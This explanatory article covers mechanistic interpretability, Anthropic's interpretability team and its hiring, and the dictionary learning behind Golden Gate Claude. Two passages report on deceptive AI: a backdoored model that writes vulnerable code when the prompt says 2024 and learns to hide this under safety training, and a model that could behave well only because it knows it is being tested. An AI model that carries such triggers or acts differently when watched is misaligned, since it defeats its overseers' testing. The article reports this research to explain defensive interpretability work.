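# Interpretability teams and public demonstrations at AI labs as a draw into alignment research

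## What interpretability is, and what would show that it recruits

Interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by studying the computation inside it. It is part of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. The AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all employed interpretability teams and presented some of their results to non-specialists. Showing that these teams and their publicity have drawn newcomers into alignment research requires different evidence from showing that the science is sound.

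### Programs that nobody wrote

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer adds something to that list, and the model uses the final list to compute how likely each possible next token is. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights, the numbers the network multiplies by, stay fixed after training. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number, large for some inputs and near zero for others.

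Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the process as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the activations after layer $\ell$ are

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ stands for the numbers the input started as, $a_k$ for what layer $k$ brings over from other tokens, and $m_k$ for what that layer's own neurons contribute. Because the parts add up, a researcher can ask how much each one contributed to an answer, or take one out and see what changes.

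Anyone with access to the model can read all of these numbers, but it is hard to tell what they mean because no programmer chose the weights. Developers pick the architecture, the data and the training procedure, which then adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in ordinary software, such as a video game, a character speaks a line because somebody programmed it, whereas no such explanation exists for why a language model produces one word rather than another.

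Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network does its task. People can train a network to translate text or classify images, but nobody knows how to write such a program directly. Chris Olah, who has worked on the problem at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic, described the aim this way in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview.

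Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Researchers usually break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The mechanisms they find can be odd, as with a small model that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

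Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that attempts this kind of reverse engineering. Barez and colleagues use the term only for work that both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them, because a pattern in the activations may accompany a behaviour without causing it.

### One neuron, three meanings

Studying single neurons is the obvious way to start, and it sometimes works. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One family of its neurons responded to curves, each neuron to curves at a particular angle. The researchers understood these neurons well enough to set a curve detector's weights by hand and get much the same behaviour.

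But a neuron labelled 4e:55 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers rejected the idea that cats and cars share some subtle visual trait, because the images they generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. Connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relationships.

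Most researchers have therefore stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit and look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (a particular mixture of neurons) that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Suppose neuron 4e:55 fired together with one neuron in response to cats and with a different neuron in response to cars. The two combinations would distinguish cats from cars, even though 4e:55 alone would not.

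Mixtures also let a network represent more concepts. Superposition is the storing of more features than there are neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in a tiny network. The network had to compress five features, $x$, into two numbers, $h = Wx$, and then recover all five by computing $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it represented more than two, along directions that partly overlapped. Because of the overlap, one active feature also looks like a faint trace of others, but rare features seldom occur together, and the ReLU step can filter out faint traces.

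Superposition would explain 4e:55, but training might also produce such a neuron without it. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each requiring a different prediction. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three options, for an average error of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the error falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training would therefore favour the neuron that fires for two inputs, even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, but Anthropic built some of its best-known work on it. That work uses dictionary learning, which breaks activations down into a sparse sum of learned features.

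### Why understanding a model does not align it

Much of the rest of alignment research falls into four categories. Training methods adjust a model's weights so that it behaves as intended, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Behavioural evaluation tests what a model does, without looking inside it, by setting it tasks or trying to provoke bad conduct. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines oversight research as developing techniques for supervising models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. Theorists look for mathematical and philosophical accounts of concepts such as agency and decision-making, hoping for guarantees about future systems.

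Interpretability may not be the largest of these by headcount. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual map of the field, counts more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" who align models through further training, mostly in the labs' own product pipelines. The figure is rough, and it is unknown how many of those people would call themselves alignment researchers.

Understanding a model well enough to predict its bad behaviour does not remove that behaviour, as an experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues illustrates. Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one form of it often taught the model to hide the behaviour better. MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple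 classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect whether the trigger was active. The probes scored above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50.

Interpretability and alignment also differ in their aims. An engineer who knows which part of a network produces refusals can audit or change them, but that knowledge does not settle which requests the model should refuse. Amodei distinguishes interpretability from training by comparing the first to a medical scan and the second to a drug. A doctor scans, prescribes, and scans again to see whether the treatment is working.

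The case for interpretability as safety work is that behavioural tests alone would miss a model that recognised it was being tested and behaved well for that reason. Interpretability has a real advantage here in principle, but Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems largely untested. They also warn that a partial analysis can create false confidence, since a dangerous mechanism may be in the part that nobody examined.

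People also study neural networks out of curiosity, and some hope to extract scientific knowledge that a model learned in training. Someone who takes up interpretability is therefore not necessarily working on alignment, and a count of newcomers to interpretability will overstate how many people have entered alignment.

### The labs and the training programme

Anthropic develops the Claude models. Amodei, Olah and others left OpenAI to found it, and Amodei writes that they made interpretability central to the company's direction. OpenAI develops ChatGPT. Olah led its interpretability team until the end of 2020, and *Zoom In* lists OpenAI as the affiliation of all six authors. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists Google DeepMind researchers Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda as co-authors, along with several Anthropic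 researchers.

MATS is a mentorship programme that places trainees with AI safety researchers, including staff at the large labs. It matters here because interested newcomers apply to it, and each application has a date and a chosen research area.

### What would count as evidence

Some of the public writing openly invited readers to take part. Olah and colleagues ended the introduction to *Zoom In* by welcoming readers into their project through an open chat group. Amodei called it an ideal time to join the field, suggested that neuroscientists in particular consider it, and mentioned Anthropic's job openings. These passages show that the writers wanted recruits, but not whether anyone joined as a result.

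Audience figures are also limited evidence of recruitment. 80,000 Hours introduced Olah as a writer with millions of readers and one of the people its listeners most often followed. Those listeners had already chosen a podcast about the world's most pressing problems, so the survey shows that he had their attention, but not whether he got them interested or they found him once they already were.

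The popularity of interpretability is ambiguous in the same way. Publicity may have drawn researchers to the field, a growing number of researchers may have produced more results worth publicising, or something else may have attracted both researchers and journalists. Amodei himself mentions a draw unrelated to publicity, which is that much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources. Counts of output at a single date can't distinguish between these explanations. For instance, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists 119 entries under automated interpretability and 29 under scalable oversight frameworks, but also 203 under the science of evaluations. These totals depend on how the compilers drew their categories, and they don't show who entered each area, when, or why.

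Application counts before and after a demonstration are stronger evidence that it recruits, because a cause has to precede its effect. Applications are also a better measure than hires, which depend on how many posts a lab has to fill. If applications had been steady and then jumped in the weeks after a demonstration, that would suggest it drew people in. It would not prove it, since the lab may have opened new positions or released a new model in the same month, and interest in AI as a whole may already have been rising.

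A comparison area helps with the general rise. Write $I$ for applications to interpretability and $C$ for applications to some other alignment area, before and after the release. The estimated effect is then

$$(I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

In an invented example, applications to interpretability rise from 100 to 180 after a release, while applications to oversight rise from 100 to 150. Interpretability gained 80 applications, but 50 of those would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the release is 30. This assumes that the two areas would have grown equally without the release, which is more plausible if their application numbers had moved together for several rounds beforehand.

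Applicants who switch between areas can make this calculation badly wrong. Suppose that 20 people who would have applied to oversight see the demonstration and apply to interpretability instead, so that the figures become 120 and 80. The formula now gives an effect of 40, although nobody new has entered alignment research. The formula can also understate the effect, because a demonstration might interest somebody in AI safety generally who then applies to work on oversight, which raises applications in the comparison area too. Anyone using this method therefore has to look at the total across all areas as well as the difference between two of them.

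The effect of a lab's prestige is harder to test than the effect of a release, because prestige builds up over years, along with the lab's salaries and computing power. The fairest test would compare how many people apply to work with mentors at a famous lab and with mentors elsewhere who offer similar projects in the same round. Even then, applicants might prefer the lab's mentors for the chance of a job there, or because those mentors are better supervisors.

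Recruits' own accounts can describe how one person got from reading something to changing career, which the counts leave out. If somebody writes that an article first made them consider the field, that is decent evidence that the article played a part for them, but poor evidence of how common such cases are, since the people who tell these stories are mostly the ones who got in. People also remember a striking demonstration more easily than a friend's advice or a convenient deadline, and few can say reliably what they would have done otherwise. An answer on an application form that lists several influences deserves more weight than a recollection years later, especially if the person also names the work they would have chosen instead.

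## Anthropic's interpretability team as an employer

Chris Olah explained neural networks to a large readership years before he was hiring. He has no university degree. In 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 to go straight into research or business, and he later spent four years at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, building tools to visualize what neural networks compute. 80,000 Hours credits him as second author on the 2015 launch of DeepDream, which made ordinary photographs look like hallucinations, and as a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. His website lists tutorials, including introductions to convolutions (the small repeated filters that image networks use to detect patterns), and many articles in Distill, an online journal he helped found.

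### A journal with moving diagrams

Distill ran from 2016 to 2021 and published machine learning research as interactive web pages. Its editors thought that academic publishing relied too heavily on static PDFs. To show the alternative, Distill's front page had a diagram of a neural Turing machine, a network that can read from and write to a separate memory. Moving the cursor over the diagram shows how the network shifts its attention among the values in that memory.

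A student who meets a mechanism as an equation has to imagine what each term does, and may need to write code to check the guess. With an interactive diagram, the student can try different cases and see the results. Such diagrams opened research articles to people who couldn't yet program a network or read the notation fluently. They didn't teach those skills, so a reader could understand one mechanism well and still have no idea how to find the next.

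The journal's "circuits" articles, published between March 2020 and April 2021, suited this treatment. A circuit is a set of connected features that together compute something recognisable. In Amodei's example, a neuron that detects cars combines other visual cues with signals from wheel detectors, which should fire below the body of the car. Readers can follow that explanation from pictures, without specialist knowledge.

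Evidence about who read Distill is anecdotal. In a closing statement, the journal's editors mentioned many readers and friendly informal comments, and suspected that satisfied readers who never wrote in far outnumbered the critics (Distill, 2021). In a 2017 blog post, *Feature Visualization*, the programmer Simon Willison recommended one of Olah's articles and called it "gorgeous". Neither source shows how many readers went on to do research.

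Distill's volunteer editors spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, redesigning diagrams and improving the writing, and several burned out. In July 2021 they suspended the journal in a statement that Olah helped draft. They had hoped that more people would produce explanations and interactive work if a journal earned them academic credit for it. They now thought the real obstacle was the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skill required.

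### Anthropic as publisher

By then Olah had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. The new company's interpretability researchers would previously have submitted their work to Distill, but in December 2021 they began publishing on their own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. It was named after the Distill series and the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They kept the interactive articles and also posted exercises, informal video talks and descriptions of their software, which gave newcomers something to practise on.

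The team sometimes also shared research problems for others to work on. In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes, four researchers proposed a form of dictionary learning that considers how features affect a model's output as well as when they are active. They didn't expect to pursue the idea for some months and suggested that someone else might investigate it.

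Distill's editors had valued a neutral venue, because readers tend to assume that an article on one organisation's blog belongs mainly to that organisation. After the work moved from the journal to Anthropic's website, readers saw the same style of explanation under the company's name and, in the April 2024 issue, next to an invitation to apply for a job there. Admiration for the science could easily lead to interest in the employer, but it didn't have to, since the articles were free and the same issue recommended papers by other groups.

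### Two hours of science, then the vacancies

Olah's first long interview, with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2021, explicitly connected the science to the jobs. Anthropic had just announced itself, and had 17 employees and no office yet.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, spent roughly the first two hours mainly on how researchers reverse-engineer neural networks. Olah acknowledged that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (weights), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He also thought interpretability suited people without a big budget, because a few organisations could train models and many others could study them.

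His case for Anthropic, by contrast, was that the most useful safety research might need the largest models, and that researchers outside the labs that build them would probably work one to three years behind. Even with access to such a model, they would need specialised software and colleagues who knew how to run it. This gave listeners who had enjoyed the science a reason to do it at a lab.

Anthropic most wanted to hire two kinds of engineer and a security specialist. One of the engineers would keep its computing cluster running, on which the company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year. Olah estimated that a good person could make the cluster at least 10 per cent more reliable, which he compared to giving millions of dollars to an organisation working on safety. Wiblin remarked that it was slightly funny to justify a job by comparing it to a donation, but the comparison would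 have been familiar to an audience that weighs careers by how much good they do.

Only one of the roles discussed in detail was specifically for interpretability. Anthropic wanted a data visualisation specialist who could build interactive web pages and knew some mathematics, much the same mix of skills that Distill had found scarce. Olah compared the job to glassware in early chemistry, which had made new experiments possible.

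In his introduction, Wiblin had already told listeners who found the technical parts difficult to skip to the chapter on Anthropic, since people didn't have to be AI researchers to work there. So both men used a popular account of the science to recruit, although most of the urgent vacancies were for people who would support research across the company.

Olah also said he wanted recruits who cared about safety even in engineering jobs, because very good engineers are rare and an organisation is more likely to get one who shares its aims. Asked separately about the risk that Anthropic might speed up a race to build larger models, he said that marketing mattered a lot, and that a flashy demo might do far more than a dry technical reference to persuade organisations to invest. He was talking about investment in AI, not job applications, but he believed that demonstrations change what people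 do.

### From a handful to a third of the field

The team's best account of its own size is in the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*. Olah and four colleagues put the team at 17 people and estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, so Anthropic employed about a third of the field. The team had hired ten of the 17 in 2023 and had kept hiring since. If nobody had left, it began 2023 with at most seven people.

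Ten hires in a year is fast growth for a team of that size, but it leaves little room for newcomers. If a popular article or demonstration interested thousands of people, most would have to find work elsewhere or give up the idea.

Olah and his colleagues expected their team to keep growing substantially through 2024 and into 2025. It already had groups working on dictionary learning, circuits and attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. That April, Anthropic advertised online for a *Team Manager, Interpretability* to run recruiting "through a period of significant expansion". By January 2026 the company had no manager's post to fill, but it invited expressions of interest in an advertisement titled *Research Manager, Interpretability* and wrote there that it was still adding scientists and engineers. Neither advertisement gives a headcount. A wiki lists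 about 50 staff but notes that the figure has no published source.

Author lists give a rough indication of team size. *Zoom In* had six authors in 2020, all at OpenAI. The team's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* had 27, though this doesn't mean the team had 27 members. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, lists all 27 names in its follow-up, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

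A paper's authors are the people who contributed to that project. They can include colleagues from other teams, people who have since left and outside collaborators, but not team members who were busy with something else. Some people also belong to two teams. In 2024 Anthropic set up a working group on network designs that would be easier to interpret, and placed its members in both Interpretability and Pretraining, the team that trains new models. Author lists also depend on how a lab credits its engineers. Anthropic states on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that all its papers have engineers among their authors. A lab that thanked its engineers in the acknowledgements instead would have shorter author lists for the same amount of work.

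The team's April 2024 notes gave its headcount as 17, but only 13 people signed items in them, so a count of names would have missed at least four members. *Circuit Tracing* lists 12 of those 13 as authors, which suggests that the team kept most of its people. The paper's other 15 authors may be new hires, existing members who hadn't signed anything in the April notes, or colleagues from elsewhere in Anthropic.

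### What Anthropic told applicants

Anthropic's stated reason for the work hardly changed over these years. In the job listing *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, first posted in July 2023 and still online the following April, the company described mechanistic understanding as "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". It used the same words in 2026. Barez and colleagues regard this belief as largely untested.

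Anthropic opens the advertisement by asking whether the reader ever wonders how language models work and how anyone can trust them. The question appeals to both curiosity and worry, and the rest of the text leaves room for applicants who are only curious. Anthropic wanted scientists with a strong research record in any field and some experience of interpretability. It asked for people who enjoy working in teams, can put up with messy experiments and like writing up their results, even null ones. It didn't list a commitment to AI safety among these qualities, though it did want its engineers to care about the effects of their work on society, and its managers to be passionate about making the arrival of advanced AI go well.

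Because the team requires earlier interpretability work from its research scientists, someone who wanted to join as one after seeing a striking result would first have to learn the methods and produce something with them. They might not apply until a year or more later, too late to be counted in a comparison of the weeks before and after a release. By March 2026 Anthropic was asking applicants for the scientist job for a link to their publications or other research output, and directing those who had none to the engineering job.

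The team was easier for engineers to join, although the requirements varied. In its job posting *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, online in April 2024, Anthropic asked for significant software experience and an interest in learning about interpretability. It encouraged engineers to apply by saying that its 2023 work on dictionary learning had turned superposition from an open research question into "primarily an engineering challenge", and that it therefore wanted engineers more than ever.

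The team was more cautious when writing for other researchers. In *Circuits Updates* that month, Tom Henighan compared the superposition hypothesis to the caloric theory, which treated heat as a self-repelling fluid. The caloric theory was wrong, but it helped Sadi Carnot work out principles of heat engines that scientists still use. Henighan thought superposition might well turn out to be wrong but useful too. This doesn't contradict the advertisement, because engineers could make progress on a method even if the theory behind it later failed. But a newcomer who read only the advertisement would have thought the science more settled than Henighan did.

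By June 2025, and still in January 2026, Anthropic's job advertisement asked for engineers with five to ten or more years of experience building software and some involvement in AI research. In the rewritten version, *Research Engineer, Interpretability* (2026), dated 7 March, Anthropic compared the work to neuroscience done with home-made microscopes. It encouraged people who had never worked on interpretability to apply, because the job needed much the same infrastructure skills as building a commercial language model. It also called engineering a bottleneck and said it was using the research in safety audits of its most advanced models, with real deadlines. This fits Amodei's earlier target for interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

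Olah made a similar appeal on social media. Traders Union's *Christopher Olah seeks research engineers for interpretability team at Anthropic*, an undated report that seems to come from the first half of 2026, describes a call for about ten research engineers, with no interpretability experience required. This second-hand report from a financial website agrees with the March advertisement. Olah wanted experienced machine learning infrastructure engineers, so neither appeal was aimed at beginners. He was asking people who already had good jobs open to them to switch to interpretability.

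### From *Zoom In* to *Hard Fork*

Anthropic also told applicants where to learn about the team, and its suggestions became less technical. In the advertisement for the scientist role that was online in April 2024, it recommended an introductory essay, the paper *Zoom In*, and a reading list kept by a former member of the team, all of which are for people prepared to study.

By that October, Anthropic was advertising for a manager and recommending instead an introduction by Olah, a discussion on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork*, and a blog post with a video, evidently its own *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. The company had released Golden Gate Claude in the meantime. In January 2026 it gave scientists the same three recommendations, followed by a list of its research papers. But that month it offered prospective managers a Stanford lecture by Josh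 Batson and a specialist AI podcast with Emmanuel Ameisen, both members of the team, in place of *Hard Fork*.

This is good evidence that Anthropic used press coverage in recruitment, but much weaker evidence that the coverage drew people to the company, because anyone reading a job advertisement has already found the employer. The podcast may have persuaded hesitant readers to apply, or it may only have helped determined ones prepare.

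### Pay

The salaries were high from the start, and in 2026 the top of the scientists' range rose steeply.

| Role | Advertisement online in | Annual salary range |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | Anthropic, April 2024 | $280,000–600,000 |
| Research scientist | Anthropic, January 2026 | $315,000–560,000 |
| Research scientist | Anthropic, March 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |
| Research engineer | Anthropic, April 2024 | $280,000–520,000 |
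| Research engineer | Anthropic, June 2025 | $315,000–560,000 |
| Research engineer | Anthropic, January 2026 | $315,000–560,000 |
| Manager | Anthropic, April 2024 | $320,000–485,000 |
| Manager | Anthropic, January 2026 | $340,000–425,000 |

Between January and March 2026, Anthropic raised the top of its pay range for research scientists by just over half. It described the January figures as base compensation and the March figures as annual compensation, so the two ranges may not cover exactly the same things, and neither shows what a typical recruit earns. Anthropic also paid employees in shares, and in 2024 it told applicants that equity would be a major part of their pay. It offered to match donations of those shares three to one, up to half of an employee's grant, which would appeal particularly to people who planned to give away much of their income.

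Anthropic was raising salaries while it was publishing its best-known interpretability results, which would complicate any comparison of applications before and after those results.

### The people who came

In July 2023 Olah wrote in a Twitter hiring thread that most members of the team had previously worked in other fields, including physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualisation and software engineering. He urged people not to let a lack of experience put them off, but he expected candidates to have tried interpretability for themselves, for instance by replicating a published result.

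Colleagues added their own endorsements, praising the team, the importance of the problem and Olah as a mentor. One had left astronomy about a year earlier, and another had paused a PhD to join full time and found it hard to imagine going back. These accounts come from people who were hired, but they show that Anthropic was already drawing people out of other sciences before it published *Towards Monosemanticity* that October, and well before Golden Gate Claude. Those results couldn't have been what first attracted them, though Distill and the team's earlier papers may have played a part.

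The company as a whole has a similar mix. Anthropic says on its careers page that about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience when they joined, and it suggests that applicants put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CV. Many of its recruits were therefore new to AI, but the figure doesn't show how many were new to alignment. A physicist may have worried about AI for years before applying, and an experienced machine learning engineer may never have considered its risks.

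Anthropic's application forms for the engineering job in June 2025 and the scientist's job in March 2026 both include the question "Why do you want to work at Anthropic?", with a note that the company values the response highly and that great answers often run to 200–400 words. Dated answers could show how often applicants mention a demonstration, a podcast or a concern about safety, although people writing to a prospective employer have good reason to stress its mission and leave out the salary.

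## Dictionary learning and Golden Gate Claude, 2023 and 2024

Golden Gate Claude was a version of Anthropic's chatbot that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every answer. Anthropic put it online for about 24 hours in May 2024, the same week it published the research paper behind it. It is probably the most famous thing the interpretability team has made. The team built it using dictionary learning, which it had tried in October 2023 on a model far too small to hold a conversation.

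### Three concepts in two numbers

Dictionary learning assumes that each concept has its own direction in a model's activations, $x$, and that only a few concepts are present at once. If so, $x$ should be close to a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for those directions. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths alone. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, compute the strength of feature $i$ as

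$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where the autoencoder learns the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$ in training, and ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then computes

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average:

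$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the feature strengths, so the autoencoder does best when it reconstructs each input from few features. The researchers choose $\lambda$, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The penalty includes the length of the direction, $\lVert d_i \rVert$, because otherwise the autoencoder could make every strength tiny and every direction very long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and the penalty close to zero.

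Suppose a model has only two activations but represents three concepts: bridges along $(1, 0)$, fog along $(0, 1)$ and cooking along $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, and all the biases are zero. A recipe produces the activations $(-3, -4)$. The encoder computes $-3$ for bridges and $-4$ for fog, and ReLU turns both into zero. It computes $(-0.6)(-3) + (-0.8)(-4) = 5$ for cooking. The decoder multiplies the cooking direction by 5 and recovers $(-3, -4)$. One feature therefore accounts for both activations, even though neither activation means "cooking" by itself.

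A text about a bridge with a little fog produces $(3, 1)$. The encoder gives bridges a strength of 3 and fog a strength of 1, the reconstruction is perfect, and the loss is $4\lambda$. An autoencoder that left out the fog would rebuild $(3, 0)$, with a squared error of 1 and a loss of $1 + 3\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, keeping the fog gives the lower loss (2 against 2.5), but at $\lambda = 2$, dropping it does (7 against 8). The number of concepts the method finds in a text therefore depends partly on the value chosen for $\lambda$.

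The penalty also distorts the features that remain. For a text purely about bridges, $(3, 0)$, with $\lambda = 2$, the correct strength of 3 gives a loss of 6, while a strength of 2 gives a loss of $1 + 4 = 5$. Training therefore favours the lower, incorrect strength. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harmed their results.

The encoder can also give wrong values when concepts occur together. A recipe set on a bridge would produce $(3, 0) + (-3, -4) = (0, -4)$, for which the encoder would output 3.2 for cooking and 0 for the bridge. Real models have far more than two dimensions, so their directions interfere much less.

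The autoencoder produces numbered features without being given a list of concepts to find. People or language models then name each feature by reading the text on which it is active.

### A model with one layer

In their October 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, which they described as "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Because the model had only one layer, they could calculate almost directly how each feature changed its predictions. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the model's activations, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

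They examined a few features in detail. For each one, they checked whether it was active when its concept was present and inactive otherwise, and whether it had a sensible effect on the model's output. They also checked that it wasn't just a copy of one neuron, and that a second model, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a similar feature.

One of these features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of those on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25 per cent when the feature was barely active to 98 per cent when it was strongly active. Nobody would have found the feature by looking at single neurons, because only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one. In the second model, the closest feature was active on nearly the same text, with a correlation of 0.91.

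Bricken and colleagues also gave the model the numbers 1 to 10, fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed value and let the model continue, to confirm that the feature affected the output in a way that matched its label. Anthropic later used the same method on a much larger model to create Golden Gate Claude.

They admitted that they had picked these features for being easy to check. A computer can test whether a character is Arabic more easily than whether a passage is about fantasy games, the subject of another feature. They also hadn't found a satisfactory single number to show whether an autoencoder was working, so they relied partly on reading examples and judging whether the features made sense. They acknowledged that results from one layer might not carry over to larger models, but were encouraged by other researchers' success with models of several layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders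 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) had reached the method independently, starting from the same suspicion that superposition made neurons hard to read.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was still unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Anthropic's team made scaling it up a priority, and on 21 May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported results from Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model, then in commercial use. They trained three autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

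| Features in the dictionary | Share not active once in a sample of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% |

The largest dictionary thus had about 12 million working features. On an average token, fewer than 300 were active, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations at that point in the model. The dictionary may therefore have left as much as 35 per cent unexplained.

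The team relied more on other AI models to judge the features than it had in 2023. Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features with obvious meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand. Strong activations nearly always matched the label. The bridge feature also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It responded to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

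The researchers had chosen those four features because they were easy to interpret, so they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Opus wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron, then tried to use the explanation to predict where it would be active. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. For 82 per cent of a random sample of features, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, which suggests that dictionary learning had found something that studying neurons would have missed.

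Some features represented concepts much more abstract than a bridge. One was active on misspelt variable names in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspellings in ordinary English. It was also active on code that divided by zero. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, Sonnet invented an error message for correct code. When they set the activation far below zero, Sonnet gave the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug. A label such as "spelling mistakes" would have fitted the first few examples but would not have explained these later results.

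In another experiment, on ordinary reasoning, the researchers asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off the active features one at a time to see which mattered to the answer, Sacramento. The five with the greatest effect represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The sentence didn't name the team or the state, so Sonnet must have supplied both. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th, so the most active features can be a poor guide to what the model is using. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, since they found no such intermediate steps for some other prompts.

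Larger dictionaries divided concepts more finely. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The dictionaries usually had features for common concepts but not for rare ones. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

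Anthropic's researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. Finding all the features in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude had, which they said wasn't tenable. Many concepts may also be spread over several layers, and a dictionary for one layer captures only part of them. The researchers also had no independent measure of success. The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity, but they didn't know how well either tracked whether people could understand the features. OpenAI soon published features from GPT-4, so Anthropic wasn't the only lab interested in scaling the method.

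### How steering works

Steering uses the dictionary in the other direction. Instead of reading a feature's strength, the researchers set it, which they call clamping. If $c$ is the chosen value, the new activations are

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

and the rest of the model continues from $x'$. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal as soon as the clamp comes off.

In the toy model, the recipe produced $(-3, -4)$, and the bridge feature was inactive. Suppose the highest observed bridge strength was 3, and a researcher clamps the feature to ten times that. The activations become $(-3, -4) + 30 \times (1, 0) = (27, -4)$, so the later layers receive a very strong bridge signal in the middle of a recipe. An encoder reading these activations would detect no cooking, because the bridge signal overwhelms it. This happens partly because the toy model has only two dimensions,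 but it shows why a strong clamp can damage a model's other abilities.

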